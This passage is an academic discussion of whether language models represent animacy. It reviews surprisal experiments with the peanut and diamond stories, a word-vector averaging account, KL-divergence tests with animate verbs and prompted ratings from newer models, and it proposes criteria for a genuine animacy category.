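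The larger models generally came closer to the human results, but size was not the only factor. By the third mention of the oar, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters no longer showed a significant difference, while OPT with 13 billion still did. All ten models are much weaker than current ones, so newer models may close the remaining gaps.

Falling surprisal for "oar" is weak evidence about animacy because language models readily copy words that have already appeared. The diamond stories avoid this problem because they compare adjectives that have not appeared before. Without the story, every model gave words like "valuable" a much lower surprisal than words like "foolish". With the story, the order reversed, and in the large models it did so in more than 90% of cases.

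This suggests that the models don't rely only on a fixed association between "diamond" and words like "valuable". But a story about eating erasers and singing songs might make "foolish" more likely no matter who or what it was about.

### Reversing the preference by averaging words

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) tested this possibility in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, using the original Dutch stories, six Dutch language models and three sets of word vectors. For the word vectors, they averaged the vectors of all the words in a story and measured how close the average was to "in love" and to "salted". Averaging ignores word order and which character did what.

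This example with invented vectors shows how it can produce the peanut effect. "Peanut" is at (0, 1), and "dancing", "smile", "singing" and "crazy" are all at (1, 0). "In love" is at (0.9, 0.3), and "salted" is at (0.3, 0.9).

| Preceding words | Average | Cosine with "in love" | Cosine with "salted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "peanut" | (0, 1) | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| All five words | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.54 |

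The preference reverses even though nothing in the calculation makes the peanut animate. We would get the same numbers if a woman had been singing and dancing while the peanut lay on a plate.

In the real experiment, two of the three sets of word vectors and two of the six language models reversed the preference. In the other four language models, the story removed the preference for words like "salted" without producing a significant preference the other way. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the human result is weaker evidence than researchers had thought for a mental model of the peanut as animate, though they do not conclude that people merely average words. A similar result in a language model is also weaker evidence that the model represents the peanut as animate.

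A better test would use stories with the same words in different roles, such as "the peanut sang to the woman" and "the woman sang to the peanut". Averages cannot distinguish these sentences, so averaging could not explain why a model predicted "in love" after "the peanut was" only when the peanut had sung. Neither study made this comparison. Even if a model passed this test, it might only have learned a pattern of word use, that the subject of "sing" is often the subject of "is in love".

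### One verb instead of a story

Hanna and colleagues also tested contexts with only a single clue that the subject was animate. They generated 10,000 unfinished sentences such as "The chair spoke and began to", using 181 nouns for concrete, inanimate things and 191 verbs that imply an animate subject. They compared each model's next-word predictions after these sentences with its predictions after "The chair began to" and after a sentence with a human subject.

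Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. With A for the human sentence and O for the odd one, it is:

D(A‖O) = Σ A(w) log₂ [A(w) / O(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next word w. Suppose that only "cry" and "sink" are possible. Their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 after the human sentence, and 0.2 and 0.8 after "The boat began to". If adding "snored" changes the second pair to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence from the human sentence falls from 1.20 bits to 0.13.

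In every model, adding the verb moved the predictions towards those for a human subject. In some of the larger models, the predictions ended up closer to those for the human sentence than to those for the ordinary inanimate one, but the larger LLaMA models did not follow this trend. Verbs for mental activity had a stronger effect than verbs for physical activity. This makes sense if the models respond to animacy, because people often say that objects dance but seldom that they volunteer.

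Individual predictions varied a lot. After "The ion misunderstood and began to", LLaMA 7B's leading predictions included "cry", "run" and "feel". After "The telephone waited and began to", its top prediction was "ring". The choice of noun affected the predictions, but people's ratings of how animate or concrete the nouns were did not explain the effect.

A single word gives much less context than a whole story, but it can still have its own associations. For example, "misunderstood" may make "cry" more likely without affecting how the model processes "ion". Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural experiments cannot show how the models achieve these results. They also did not test people on the short sentences or their English translations.

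### Asking newer models how surprising a story is

Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, repeated several of these experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama 2 models and two Mistral models. Word probabilities are not available for some of these models, so the researchers asked each one to rate from 0 to 30 how surprising a story was. The ratings for inanimate characters started high and fell towards those for animate characters. As in the earlier work, only the largest models stopped showing a significant difference by the third mention.

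These ratings are a different kind of evidence from surprisal. A model could rate a talking apple pie as surprising because it has learned what people say about such stories, regardless of the probability it would assign to the words. Li and colleagues found that their two methods sometimes disagreed, and they consider prompting alone an unreliable way to assess models' linguistic knowledge.

Ranaldi and colleagues also asked models to choose the acceptable sentence in a pair, and GPT-4 did better than people on one of the two sets of pairs. But some of the published examples do not test animacy. "The glove was noticed by some woman" counts as acceptable and "The glove was noticed by some mouse" does not, although a mouse is animate. A model that treated mice as animate could be marked wrong.

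The corpus analysis by Li and colleagues left some of the models' sensitivity to animacy unexplained, but patterns of word use could still explain the rest. A corpus analysis can rule out only the patterns it counts, and a model could be using a subtler one, such as the similarity between a noun and thousands of others.

### Criteria for a genuine category

Evidence for a category of animacy would be stronger if the grouping survived when researchers removed the cues that usually accompany animacy. It would also be stronger if the grouping extended to new cases, served more than one task, and allowed for mistakes about whether something is animate.

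Zhu and colleagues show how to remove cues from training text. They trained small language models on three versions of a text of about ten million word pieces of speech to children. They left the first version unchanged. In the second, they kept each sentence's main verb but swapped the surrounding content words for others of the same part of speech, so that "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built". In the third, they shuffled the words. Shuffling harmed the models' knowledge of verbs more than swapping did, especially for mental verbs, while swapping did more harm to their knowledge of nouns.

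The result for nouns suggests that a cluster of animate nouns would depend heavily on which words occur near them, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure animacy. A direct test would be to remove every sentence in which a particular animal eats, thinks or walks, then check whether its name still clustered with the names of other animals. In image networks, look-alike objects can similarly separate what a thing is from how it looks, but words have no appearance that could be used this way.

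New cases provide better evidence. "Zog" landed among the human nouns without any training on the word, and the models in Hanna and colleagues' study treated peanuts and chairs more like people when the context portrayed them as animate. But in each case, familiar words surrounded the new item. Coral is a harder case because it is alive, but people mostly write about it as if it were rock. If telling a model that coral is alive changed its predictions about coral in many unrelated contexts, a simple link between "coral" and a few neighbouring words could not explain the change.

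Evidence from several tasks is useful because the cues differ between tasks. Animacy affects which noun people take to be the agent, which subjects a verb accepts, and what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the ball because it was red". If the model used one internal grouping for all of these tasks, moving a noun across the grouping's boundary should change its behaviour on each. Punzo and colleagues found circuits that only partly carried over to related tasks, and they suggest that animacy may be too varied for a single circuit. They did not test pronouns, animals or objects that act like people, so a more general mechanism could still exist.

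The possibility of error is the hardest criterion to meet. As with the doll in the nursery stories, a model that only predicts text could group coral with inanimate things and still correctly predict what people write next. On Shea's rule this would not count as a mistake, because the outputs are only about words. An error about animacy can show up in such a model when the next word depends on animacy, as when a story makes the peanut a character and the model still predicts "salted".

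Chat models receive further training, in which people or automated graders reward good answers. If some of that training rewards true answers to questions like "Is coral alive?", the correct output depends on coral itself as well as on the words people usually write. Shea's rule could then assign "is alive" to a cluster that affects those answers, even if the model formed the cluster earlier by predicting text. Researchers would still have to show that the answers depend on that cluster and that moving "coral" into it corrects the answers about coral.
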